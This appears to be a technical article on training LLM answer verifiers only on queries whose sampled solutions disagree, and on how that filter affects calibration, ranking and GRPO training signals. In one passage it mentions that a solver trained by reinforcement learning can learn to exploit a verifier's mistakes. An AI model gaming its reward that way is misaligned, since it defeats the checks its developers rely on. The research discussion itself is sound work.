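# Training verifiers only on queries whose sampled solutions disagree: reasons, effects and risks for calibration

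## What are a verifier, a disagreement filter and calibration?

A verifier is a machine-learning model trained to judge whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The solutions come from a solver, a large language model that can write many solutions to the same query, such as a mathematics problem or programming task, some right and some wrong. To train a verifier, developers need solutions labelled as correct or incorrect, which they usually get by running a solver several times on each query. They often then discard every query on which the attempts all agreed and train only on the rest, on the view that disagreement marks the hard and informative cases. This filter changes the mix of right and wrong solutions in the training set, and may therefore change what the verifier's output probabilities mean.

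The sampling recipe comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021). They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so a solution with flawed reasoning counted as correct if its answer was right. They trained a second model, the verifier, on these labelled solutions. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions per problem and the system returned the highest-scoring one. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. The recipe does not discard problems whose solutions agree.

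### Kinds of verifier, and their uses

A verifier receives a query and a candidate solution. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses the standard names, discriminative and generative, for two kinds of verifier. A discriminative verifier returns a number. The one in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) is about as small as possible, with a single linear layer that reads the solver's internal representation of the last token and a sigmoid function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. The one in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) plans a list of checks, works through them with a Python interpreter, and finishes with "True" or "False".

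Generative verifiers can also give a number. Zhang and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". That number may not match the chance that the solution is correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) takes similar token probabilities from models that assess their own answers, and treats them as probabilities of correctness only after recalibrating them on labelled items.

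Generating the written reasoning takes a lot of compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, counted the arithmetic operations for 32 solutions to a problem from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Scoring the solutions with a discriminative verifier took 2% of the compute used to generate them. One pass of a generative verifier took over 50% more compute than generating them. The comparison somewhat favors the discriminative verifier, because it had 1.5 billion parameters and the generative one had 32 billion.

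The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each distinct final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. On AIME 2025 with 32 samples, Montgomery and colleagues got 60.8% accuracy from best-of-N, 66.6% from a plain vote with no verifier, and 68.8% from the weighted vote. So a verifier can be a poor selector by itself and still improve a vote. The effect is easiest to understand with two samples, where a plain vote cannot settle a disagreement. In that setting, Bondarenko and colleagues raised accuracy from 70.0% to 72.7% on a set of 500 mathematics problems by weighting the votes.

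A verifier can also accept or reject a single answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which the solver keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. As the number of allowed attempts grows, the system's accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. A system that cannot resample may abstain or pass the query to a person when the verifier rejects an answer.

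A verifier can also supply the reward when developers improve a solver by reinforcement learning, but the solver can then learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a weak verifier may reward spurious solutions, while an overly strict one can limit exploration.

### Two disagreement filters

The k solutions sampled independently for one query form a group. The *answer-disagreement filter* keeps a query if its group contains at least two different final answers, so it needs no answer key. The *mixed-correctness filter* keeps a query if its group contains at least one correct and one incorrect solution, which requires an answer key or some other source of labels. Recent systems, including those of Zhang and colleagues and Montgomery and colleagues, filter by correctness.

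Four toy queries with four samples each are enough to separate the two rules.

| Query and right answer | Sampled answers | Answer-disagreement filter | Mixed-correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 9 (21) | 21, 21, 21, 21 | drops | drops |
| 15% of 80 (12) | 12, 12, 12, 15 | keeps | keeps |
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together; the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Price of the ball? ($0.05) | $0.10, $0.10, $0.10, $0.10 | drops | drops |
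| 47 × 83 × 29 (113,129) | 113,029; 112,129; 113,229; 103,129 | keeps | drops |

The two filters give different results only on the long multiplication query. Its four answers all differ, so the answer-disagreement filter keeps it, but all four are wrong, so the mixed-correctness filter drops it. Both filters drop the bat-and-ball query, on which the solver makes the same mistake every time. Without an answer key, nothing distinguishes that group from the one for 12 + 9, whose answers also all match. A key would show that the bat-and-ball answers are wrong, but the mixed-correctness filter still drops the query because none of its answers is right.

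If each query has one right answer, and the software that compares answers treats equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, then every query that passes the mixed-correctness filter also passes the answer-disagreement filter, because a correct and an incorrect solution cannot end in the same answer. Some tasks have several right answers, such as the logical satisfiability problems that Lu and colleagues include, where any assignment that meets the constraints is correct. A query whose four sampled solutions gave different correct assignments would pass the answer-disagreement filter but fail the mixed-correctness filter.

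Filtering changes the base rate, the share of solutions that are correct, even in this small table. The rate is 7 out of 16 before filtering, 3 out of 8 after the answer-disagreement filter, and 3 out of 4 after the mixed-correctness filter. A verifier whose scores are supposed to be probabilities learns from whichever mix of correct and incorrect solutions its developers choose.

### Calibration and discrimination

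Calibration is how closely a verifier's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the solutions that a calibrated verifier scores at 0.8, about 80% are correct. Calibration depends on the set of solutions as well as the verifier, so a verifier that is calibrated on one set may not be calibrated on another. Discrimination is the ability to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

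Suppose a verifier scores ten solutions, four correct and six incorrect, and gives every correct one 0.95 and every incorrect one 0.85. It ranks the solutions perfectly, but its scores are very poor estimates of the probability that a solution is correct. About 85% of the solutions that score 0.85 should be correct, and here none of the six is.

Researchers put numbers on this with a few standard measures:

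- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 1, the maximum.
- **Expected calibration error** (ECE) groups solutions into bins by score, takes the gap between mean score and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Here that gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53, where 0 is ideal.
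- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. It responds to both properties. Here it is 0.43, and lower is better.

Conversely, giving all ten solutions a score of 0.4, the base rate, reduces ECE to zero but lowers AUROC to 0.5, the level of random guessing. The Brier score improves from 0.43 to 0.24, even though the scores have become useless for choosing between solutions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error and no discrimination.

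Something close to this turns up in practice. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, records the confidence that models express in their own proofs. One setting of Claude Opus 4.8 had 2.0% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of only 1.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, had 18.1% accepted and an error of 10.8%. The low error is consistent with a model that puts its confidence near 2% every time, and it is no evidence that the model can pick out its rare good proofs. (These are solvers rating themselves. A trained verifier could fall into the same pattern on a set with a very low base rate.)

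Common training losses push towards calibration. Cobbe and colleagues minimised the squared error between score and label, which has the same form as the Brier score. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, use binary cross-entropy. In expectation, both losses are lowest when the score equals the frequency of correct solutions in the training data, given what the verifier can observe.

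### Which uses need calibrated scores

Best-of-N selection does not need calibrated scores. It compares only solutions to the same query, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the choice the same. A verifier that scored a correct solution at 0.02 and all the others at 0.01 would still select the correct one.

But the ranking has to hold within each query, and the usual AUROC does not measure that because it is computed over all solutions to all queries at once. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. One question has nine correct responses out of ten, and every response scores 1. Another has one correct response out of ten, and every response scores 0. Pooled AUROC is 0.9, but AUROC within each question is 0.5, so the scores can't help choose a response to either question.

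*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the general relation as

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between),

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same query. In the counterexample only 18 of the 100 such pairs do, so the comparison between easy and hard questions swamps everything else. A score that depends on the query alone always has a within-query AUROC of exactly one half.

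Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well a judge's scores work for choosing among responses to the same prompt. The judge was GPT-5, a general-purpose model, scoring chat responses, so the numbers do not transfer directly to trained verifiers. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole data set and at 0.27 within prompts. Selecting the best of four responses by score captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Ties caused part of the shortfall, since the judge used only about 20 distinct values and two-thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were tied.

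Within-query AUROC is defined only for mixed groups, since a group whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect has no correct–incorrect pair to compare. Evaluations of selection therefore often apply the mixed-correctness filter to the test set. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does this because every selector does equally well on the excluded prompts. This is a sound way to measure selection, but it cannot be used to check whether the verifier gives sensible probabilities on the excluded queries.

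Weighted voting doesn't need exact probabilities, but it needs more than a perfect ranking. Of the ten solutions, the four correct ones score 0.95 and the six incorrect ones 0.85. If the incorrect ones share a final answer, that answer wins the vote by 5.1 to 3.8. With scores of 1 and 0, the right answer would have won by 4 to 0. Multiplying all scores by the same positive factor doesn't change which answer wins, but adding a constant to all of them can.

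When a verifier's scores are used as rewards, the effect of an error in them depends on the training method. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every solution in a group scores 0.3 too high, the error cancels. The spacing between scores still matters, and their level also matters if developers first convert each score to a pass or a fail at some cut-off.

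Calibration is indispensable for setting acceptance thresholds and for deferring to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to answer if the calibrated confidence is at or above a threshold and otherwise hand the query to a human. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.8 expects at most one accepted answer in five to be wrong. All ten solutions above meet that threshold, so none goes to a human, although six are wrong. A threshold of 0.9 would have separated the correct solutions from the wrong ones, but nobody could know that from the scores alone.

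An operator who has labelled solutions can find a working threshold by trial. Kim and colleagues propose this method for deciding when a solver may stop generating. The scores then need not be probabilities, but they must be comparable across queries, and the labelled solutions must resemble those that come up in use.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a miscalibrated verifier, whose score is the fraction of a solution's checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out items, 81% of them correct, the raw score was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes on labelled data, reduced the ECE to 0.060. An increasing logistic curve keeps scores in the same order, so a best-of-N system would have made the same choices before and after, but a person deciding which answers to check would have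 had noticeably better calibrated scores.

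## Why would disagreement mark the queries worth training on?

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier without a disagreement filter. There are four arguments for using one, and they differ a good deal in strength. Only one is a proof, and it holds for just some training objectives.

### Choosing among candidates

A verifier that picks one solution from a group can affect the outcome only if the group contains both correct and incorrect solutions. If all the solutions are correct or all are incorrect, every choice gives the same result.

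*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models and verifiers, reports how much a verifier can improve on a plain vote. Its developers compared ways of choosing one solution from groups of eight, drawn from a pool written by eight models. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the vote was right 64.95% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have been right 77.21% of the time. Their 72-billion-parameter verifier was right 69.53% of the time, achieving a little over a third of the possible gain. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the vote reached 96.22% and a perfect chooser would have reached 98.86%, so a verifier could add at most 2.64 percentage points. On the competition problems of OlympiadBench, the vote reached 42.69% and a perfect chooser would have reached 59.00%. In the other 41% of OlympiadBench groups, all eight solutions were wrong, so no verifier could have chosen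 a right one.

Weighted voting has the same limit. If a verifier gives every solution to a query the same score, the weighted vote becomes an unweighted vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) therefore evaluates a confidence signal only on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question, much as within-query AUROC does.

This reasoning fits the mixed-correctness filter exactly but the answer-disagreement filter only loosely. On the long multiplication query above, the sampled answers differ but are all wrong, so a verifier can only choose one wrong answer over another.

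This argument shows where a verifier's choices matter, but it doesn't follow that developers should train only there, as they infer. A group of uniformly correct algebra solutions could still teach a verifier what sound algebra looks like, which would help it in a mixed group later. And if a verifier accepts or rejects single answers, its decisions matter in every group, including one where all eight solutions are wrong and it should reject each of them.

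### Objectives that get nothing from uniform groups

Many verifiers learn from a ranking loss, which uses only the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same query. The Bradley-Terry model turns this difference into a probability that the correct solution wins, σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) applies it to six solutions per query. If c of them are correct, the loss for the query is

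L = −1/(c(6 − c)) · Σ log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where the sum runs over all c(6 − c) correct–incorrect pairs. A 3–3 split gives nine pairs and a 1–5 split gives five. When c is 0 or 6 there are no pairs, so the sum is empty and the factor in front of it divides by zero. The Qwen developers drop those queries, and with this loss they give up nothing by doing so, because a uniform group could not have changed the verifier. The loss has no preference for even splits either. It averages over the pairs, so a 1–5 split counts as much as a 3–3 split.

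The same thing happens when solvers are trained with GRPO. Suppose a solver writes G solutions to a query, c of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The mean reward is c/G, and each solution's advantage, the number that multiplies its contribution to the update, starts out as its reward minus this mean. If the solutions are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, drops such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It does this because the number of prompts the solver always got right kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch had any effect.

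What about the queries in between? For a query with pass rate p, the reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since r² = r, the variance is

E[r²] − (E[r])² = p − p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this means for a single update. Let d = √(c(G − c))/G, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. After GRPO divides by d, each correct solution has advantage (G − c)/(Gd) and each incorrect one −c/(Gd). Adding up the c correct and G − c incorrect solutions and dividing by G gives

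update = d · (average gradient of the correct solutions − average gradient of the incorrect ones),

where a solution's gradient is the direction that would make the solver more likely to write it. With eight solutions the multiplier d is 0.5 for a 4–4 split, 0.33 for a 1–7 split and 0 for a uniform group. Bay and Yearick also give the chance that a group is uniform, pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Using the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform.

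The case for dropping uniform groups is therefore arithmetic, but there is less support for preferring evenly split ones. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which calls p(1 − p) a query's learnability, notes that hardly anyone has studied how training varies with learnability once it is above zero. It mentions one proof that a simple reinforcement learning method improves most on the most learnable queries, but the proof needs strong assumptions. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a lower bound on the learning signal that is proportional to p(1 − p). The Qwen developers followed a similar intuition and trained their solver only on queries with two to five correct solutions out of eight.

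All of this describes a solver learning from its own attempts. When developers train a generative verifier with GRPO, the algorithm compares the verifier's verdicts on a single solution, so some developers filter on those verdicts.

A verifier trained on absolute labels, correct or incorrect, still learns from uniform groups, where the solutions are all correct or all wrong. With binary cross-entropy, a score s = σ(z) and a label y of 1 or 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is s − y. If the verifier scores every solution in an all-correct group 0.7, the derivative is −0.3 and training pushes the scores up. If it gives the same scores to an all-wrong group, the derivative is +0.7 and training pushes them down more strongly. The signal disappears only when the verifier already scores the group perfectly, so the filter discards labelled examples that the verifier would have learned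 from.

*AceMath* compares a ranking loss with cross-entropy on a data set built for the ranking loss, from which the uniform groups had already been removed. At 72 billion parameters, the ranking loss gave 69.53% and cross-entropy gave 68.66%. Because the cross-entropy verifier was also trained without the uniform groups, the comparison doesn't show whether they would have helped it.

### Separating solutions from queries

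Suppose a solver gets nearly all arithmetic queries right and nearly all combinatorics queries wrong. A verifier can then look accurate by giving high scores to arithmetic and low scores to combinatorics, without checking the steps. Training on right and wrong solutions to the same query is supposed to prevent this.

The shortcut can score well when results are pooled across queries. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a task. One predictor used only the difficulty of each task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945, although within a task it could only score 0.5. Predictors that used the agent's run scored 0.73 to 0.75 pooled, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within a task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reports a similar result for a probe of a solver's internal state after four tokens of reasoning, which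 scored 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within a problem. These are not trained verifiers, but a verifier trained on pooled data could take the same shortcut.

A ranking loss blocks it completely. Write the verifier's score as b(x) + h(x, y), where b depends only on the query x and h also depends on the solution y. In the difference between two solutions to the same query, b(x) cancels, so nothing the verifier infers from the topic alone can lower the loss. (This also leaves the absolute level of the scores open.)

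With absolute labels, the filter only partly prevents a verifier from doing well by judging how easy a query is instead of whether each solution is correct. Suppose a filtered set has six solutions per query, with five correct solutions for half the queries and one for the other half. A verifier that ignores the solutions and scores the easier queries higher still gets a pooled AUROC of 0.83. To make that strategy useless, developers also have to balance the labels within each query, with as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. *AceMath* aims for this balance when it selects its six solutions.

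Contrast within a query also leaves in place shortcuts that depend on the solution. If correct solutions tend to be shorter or tidier, a verifier can learn to reward those traits. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how changes to a small verifier's input affected its ranking of 4 to 32 solutions per problem. Deleting the question changed the ranking less than any other alteration. A verifier that ranks solutions in nearly the same order without seeing the question is mostly judging whether they are coherent, and filtering for disagreement would not correct that.

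It is also not obvious that a verifier should ignore how hard a query looks, since that is good evidence about how likely a particular solution is to be correct.

### Query by committee

The oldest argument comes from active learning, where a learner chooses which examples a teacher should label. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky draw a committee of hypotheses at random from the version space, the set of all hypotheses that agree with every label so far. They then look for an input on which half the committee votes yes and half votes no. The teacher's label for this input removes the hypotheses that got it wrong, and the process repeats with a new committee.

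Their simplest example is a guessing game. The learner tries to find a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers, and the teacher says whether each is higher or lower than the hidden one. The version space is the interval in which the hidden number can still lie. Naming the midpoint halves this interval, so ten questions reduce it to about a thousandth. Once the interval is short, numbers named at random mostly fall outside it, where the learner already knows the answer. After n questions, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n if the numbers are random, but it falls exponentially with n if they are midpoints.

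The even split matters because of how much information the label carries. If a share q of the version space votes yes, the expected information from the label is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

That is one bit at q = 1/2, 0.47 bits at q = 0.1, and zero when there is no disagreement. A real version space is usually too complicated to measure, so the committee serves as a sample of it.

The committee needs only two members in the version that Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analyse in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. The learner takes a random unlabelled example, draws two hypotheses from the version space, and asks for the label only if they disagree. Two random members disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which has the same shape as the reward variance above and also peaks at q = 1/2. Freund and colleagues proved that the prediction error falls exponentially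 with the number of labels if the expected information per label stays above some positive bound. They also showed that this condition holds for perceptrons, a simple kind of linear classifier, when the data are close to uniformly distributed.

Freund and colleagues also warn that a learner can gain information from every label without improving on every kind of example. Suppose there are two hidden numbers, each relevant to half of the examples. A learner that keeps halving the range of possible values for the first number gains a full bit from each label but never improves on the examples that depend on the second. Information per label doesn't measure how often each kind of example comes up. Query by committee avoids this problem because it filters a natural stream of examples, in which both kinds keep appearing. The proofs also assume that labels are never wrong, and Freund and colleagues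 left the noisy case open. Labels for verifier training do contain errors. *AceMath* notes that software for comparing answers sometimes marks a correct answer as incorrect because of its format.

### Hard to solve, hard to check

The analogy between query by committee and verifier training fails because the disagreement comes from a different model. In query by committee, the members are drawn from the learner's own version space, so their disagreement measures the learner's uncertainty. When developers select queries on which a solver's samples disagree, the disagreement measures the solver's uncertainty, but the verifier is the learner. The solver's pass rate p replaces q, the share of the learner's hypotheses that vote yes, and the theory doesn't imply that p and q should match.

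Query by committee also changes its selection as the learner improves, because the committee agrees on more examples and the filter moves to those the committee still disagrees on. But a fixed solver's solutions keep disagreeing on the same queries, however much the verifier has learned. Query by committee uses disagreement to decide which examples to label, but the mixed-correctness filter needs the labels before it can run, so only the answer-disagreement filter could save any labelling.

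A query can easily be harder to solve than to check. A solver may give many different answers when asked for the prime factors of 8,633, but anyone can check 89 × 97 with one multiplication. Conversely, a large solver may have memorised an obscure physical constant and give it correctly every time, while a small verifier that never learned the constant cannot check it. Filtering for disagreement keeps the factoring query and drops the query about the constant, even though the verifier needs training on the latter.

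Zhang and Gong (2026) observe in *Generative Verification* that nearly all active learning methods for object detection select images using the model they are trying to improve, and so miss the errors it makes with confidence. They instead have a second, independent model relabel each detected object, and select the images on which the two models disagree. The model being trained is still one of the two compared, whereas disagreement among a solver's sampled solutions doesn't involve the verifier being trained.

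Solver disagreement tracks how hard a query is to solve. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) compared three ways of estimating difficulty without an answer key, and the number of different answers among the samples followed true difficulty more closely than response length or the number of failed outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied at some scale whether queries that are hard for the solver are also hard for the verifier.

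The study used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Fifteen models, from 2-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o, served as both solvers and verifiers. Each solver wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the average pass rate across all solvers defined the problem's difficulty. The verifiers then judged eight solutions per problem from each solver, four correct and four incorrect where possible. All the verifiers were generative, but they were general-purpose models following a prompt, with no special training in verification.

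The study found that verifiers accepted a growing share of correct solutions from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Case studies suggest that this is because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they reject correct solutions when their own answers are wrong.

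Error detection depended much more on which model had written the solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues restricted this comparison to problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake, so easier problems cannot explain the gap. Weak solvers tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned coherently from it.

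Some of this evidence supports the filter. Verifiers already recognise correct solutions to easy problems, so they probably learn the least from all-correct groups. The study also found that discarding the solutions a verifier rejected raised the share of correct ones by at most 10 percentage points on the easiest and hardest problems, and by more on those in between. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a solver with a pass rate of 95% can gain only five points.

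If verifiers miss errors about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, then a verifier is about as likely to accept an incorrect solution from an all-wrong group as one from a mixed group, yet the filter discards the all-wrong group. This is an inference, since the hardest quarter of the problems by average pass rate is not the same as the all-wrong groups of a single solver. But the case for keeping these groups is stronger for verifiers that reason at length. Zhou, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two of these, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Both missed errors more often on harder problems, and most often on the hardest, where all-wrong groups are most common.

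## How have verifiers been trained this way, and did the filter help?

Verifiers trained on filtered data choose better solutions than several baselines, but the experiments don't show how much the filter contributed. Montgomery et al. and Zhang et al. both apply the mixed-correctness filter, and neither group trained a comparison verifier on unfiltered data. Their training recipes do show what the filter selects, and in some training stages the loss function determines what the filter can change.

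### One solution from each of ten solvers

Montgomery and colleagues started with about 32,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from Chinese school exams to international olympiads. They collected one solution to each problem from each of ten reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models distilled from it, and three others. They deleted the models' preliminary reasoning and kept the final write-up. A program called Math-Verify extracted each final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. They discarded the problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, "since they contain no learnable signal".

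In a shorter version of the work, *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues report that 11,670 problems, or about 36%, passed the filter. The team had already generated ten labelled solutions for each of the roughly 20,000 discarded problems, about 200,000 in total, so the filter saved training compute but no sampling compute. Neither version reports how many of the discarded problems had only correct solutions and how many had only incorrect ones, so it is unknown whether the filter raised or lowered the base rate.

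The verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with its output layer replaced by a small network that returns one number, r. Its loss is

L = −1/(|P||N|) · Σ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (λ/2) · E[r²],

where P is the set of correct solutions, N the set of incorrect ones, and the sum runs over every pair of a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j. The left-hand term is the Bradley-Terry ranking loss that the Qwen developers used. The other term, with λ = 0.01, penalises large scores and keeps them centred around zero. All a uniform group could do under this loss is pull its own scores towards zero, so "no learnable signal" is a fair description for this verifier.

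Adding a constant to every score in a group leaves the ranking term unchanged, so the penalty alone sets the group's overall level, and it is smallest when the scores average zero. Suppose the verifier scores correct solutions higher than incorrect ones by a gap D. At that minimum, if nine of ten solutions are correct, the correct ones score 0.1D and the incorrect one −0.9D. If only one of ten is correct, it scores 0.9D and the others −0.1D. A correct solution to an easy problem would therefore score lower than a correct solution to a hard one. This derivation assumes the verifier can recognise how hard a problem is, and with such a small λ the penalty pushes scores only weakly toward these values. The effect does no harm within a problem, but it is a reason not to compare scores across problems.

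Using ten solvers also changes what a mixed group means. If a strong model always solves a problem and a weak one never does, the group is mixed even though neither model's results vary. The validation data suggest that this happens often. Montgomery and colleagues set aside 250 problems from the filtered training set and sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of four solvers of different sizes. Of the resulting 1,000 groups, one per problem and solver, only 691 were mixed. The largest solver, with 32 billion parameters, produced mixed groups on 147 of the 250 problems. On the other 41%, its solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, although the ten solvers together had given mixed results on every one of those problems.

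Mixing solvers may also give the verifier a shortcut. If the stronger models write in a recognisable style, the verifier can score that style highly without checking the mathematics. The ranking loss doesn't prevent this, because the style varies between solutions to the same problem. The team did not test for this shortcut.

### Eight solutions, then eight verdicts

Zhang and colleagues train a generative verifier, and they filter at two points on two different kinds of disagreement.

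They take questions from three public mathematics collections, have a single solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write eight solutions to each, and drop the questions where all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect. They say they do this for diversity, and don't mention calibration or the base rate. A language model then checks each remaining solution in writing, running Python where needed, and ends with a verdict. They keep only the checks whose verdict matches the solution's label. To produce the verifier, they train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 15,000 of these checks by supervised fine-tuning.

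Zhang and colleagues then train the verifier with GRPO on another 50,000 examples. The verifier writes eight checks of the same solution and earns +1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. Following DAPO, they drop any group whose eight rewards are all equal, because its advantages in GRPO are all zero.

So the filter on questions depends on the *solver's* success, and the filter during reinforcement learning depends on the *verifier's* success. Imagine a question with three correct and five incorrect solutions, which passes the filter on questions. Three of the incorrect solutions might fare as follows during reinforcement learning:

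- One contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. The verifier rejects it in all eight checks, so it drops out.
- One loses a root by dividing by an expression that can be zero. The verifier rejects it in three checks out of eight, so it stays.
- One rests on a natural misreading of the question. The verifier accepts it in all eight checks, so it drops out too, although the verifier is wrong every time.

GRPO cannot learn from the misreading as long as every verdict is the same, so little is lost by dropping it. That reasoning does not justify the filter on questions. If the solver had lost the root in all eight solutions, Zhang and colleagues would have discarded the question before the verifier saw it, even if the verifier's verdicts on such a solution would have split 4–4, the split that gives the largest update.

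Keeping only checks that reach the right verdict skews the training data in a similar way. An incorrect solution that the checking model accepts every time adds nothing to the 15,000 examples, and one that it usually accepts is likely to add few. The supervised stage therefore favours solutions that the checking model could already judge correctly.

According to the appendix, Zhang and colleagues also had an untrained Qwen3-4B judge the samples eight times, and they used the number of correct judgments to group the data by difficulty. They don't specify which groups went into which stage, so the description isn't enough to reproduce the final mix of examples.

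### Other ways of choosing examples

Developers can also select by the verifier's performance without discarding its worst failures. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) work on mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Their system splits the verifier's job between a proposer, which reads a proof and lists possible errors, and a validator, which judges one proposed error at a time as substantial, minor or not real. The system rejects a proof if the validator confirms at least one substantial error with enough votes.

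Nie and colleagues train only the validator. Each training example consists of a problem, a proof, a proposed error and a label for whether that error justifies rejecting the proof. The untrained validator first judges each example five times, and they drop the example if all five verdicts are right but keep it if all five are wrong. This leaves 1,687 examples, and the proposed error is substantial in 784 of them.

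They then train with GRPO, in which a group of eight identical rewards still produces no update. Keeping examples that the validator got wrong five times out of five can still help, because the sixth verdict may be right. If the validator is right 10% of the time on some example, the chance of five wrong verdicts in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a rule that dropped all-wrong examples would usually drop this one. During training, a group of eight verdicts on the same example would include at least one right verdict with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Training runs for 400 steps with 32 examples each, so each example is visited between seven and eight times on average. The example would almost certainly produce an update at some point, and the validator might also have improved in the meantime. An offline filter based on a few samples removes an example permanently, whereas GRPO skips the update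 only on visits where all eight rewards are identical.

There is a stricter rule in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), a report by the Foundation Model Team of the carmaker XPeng, though the team uses it to prepare data for a solver. The current model writes n solutions to each prompt, with n at least 4, and the team keeps the prompt if the measured pass rate p̂ satisfies

2/n ≤ p̂ ≤ (n − 2)/n.

The filter requires at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. With eight samples, it keeps a prompt if two to six are correct. With four, it keeps a prompt only if the solutions split evenly, which happens just 37.5% of the time even when the true pass rate is one half. The team doesn't explain why it requires two of each, but one plausible benefit is that a single lucky guess or marking error can't make an otherwise uniform group pass the filter.

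| Work | Model in training | What the developers sample | What they drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and colleagues | Verifier | One solution per query from each of ten solvers | Queries with ten correct or ten incorrect solutions |
| Zhang and colleagues, before training | Verifier | Eight solutions per query | Queries with eight correct or eight incorrect solutions |
| Zhang and colleagues, during GRPO | Verifier | Eight verdicts per solution | Solutions with eight right or eight wrong verdicts |
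| Nie and colleagues, before training | Verifier | Five verdicts per proposed error | Proposed errors with five right verdicts |
| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | Solver | Four or more solutions per query | Queries with fewer than two correct or fewer than two incorrect solutions |

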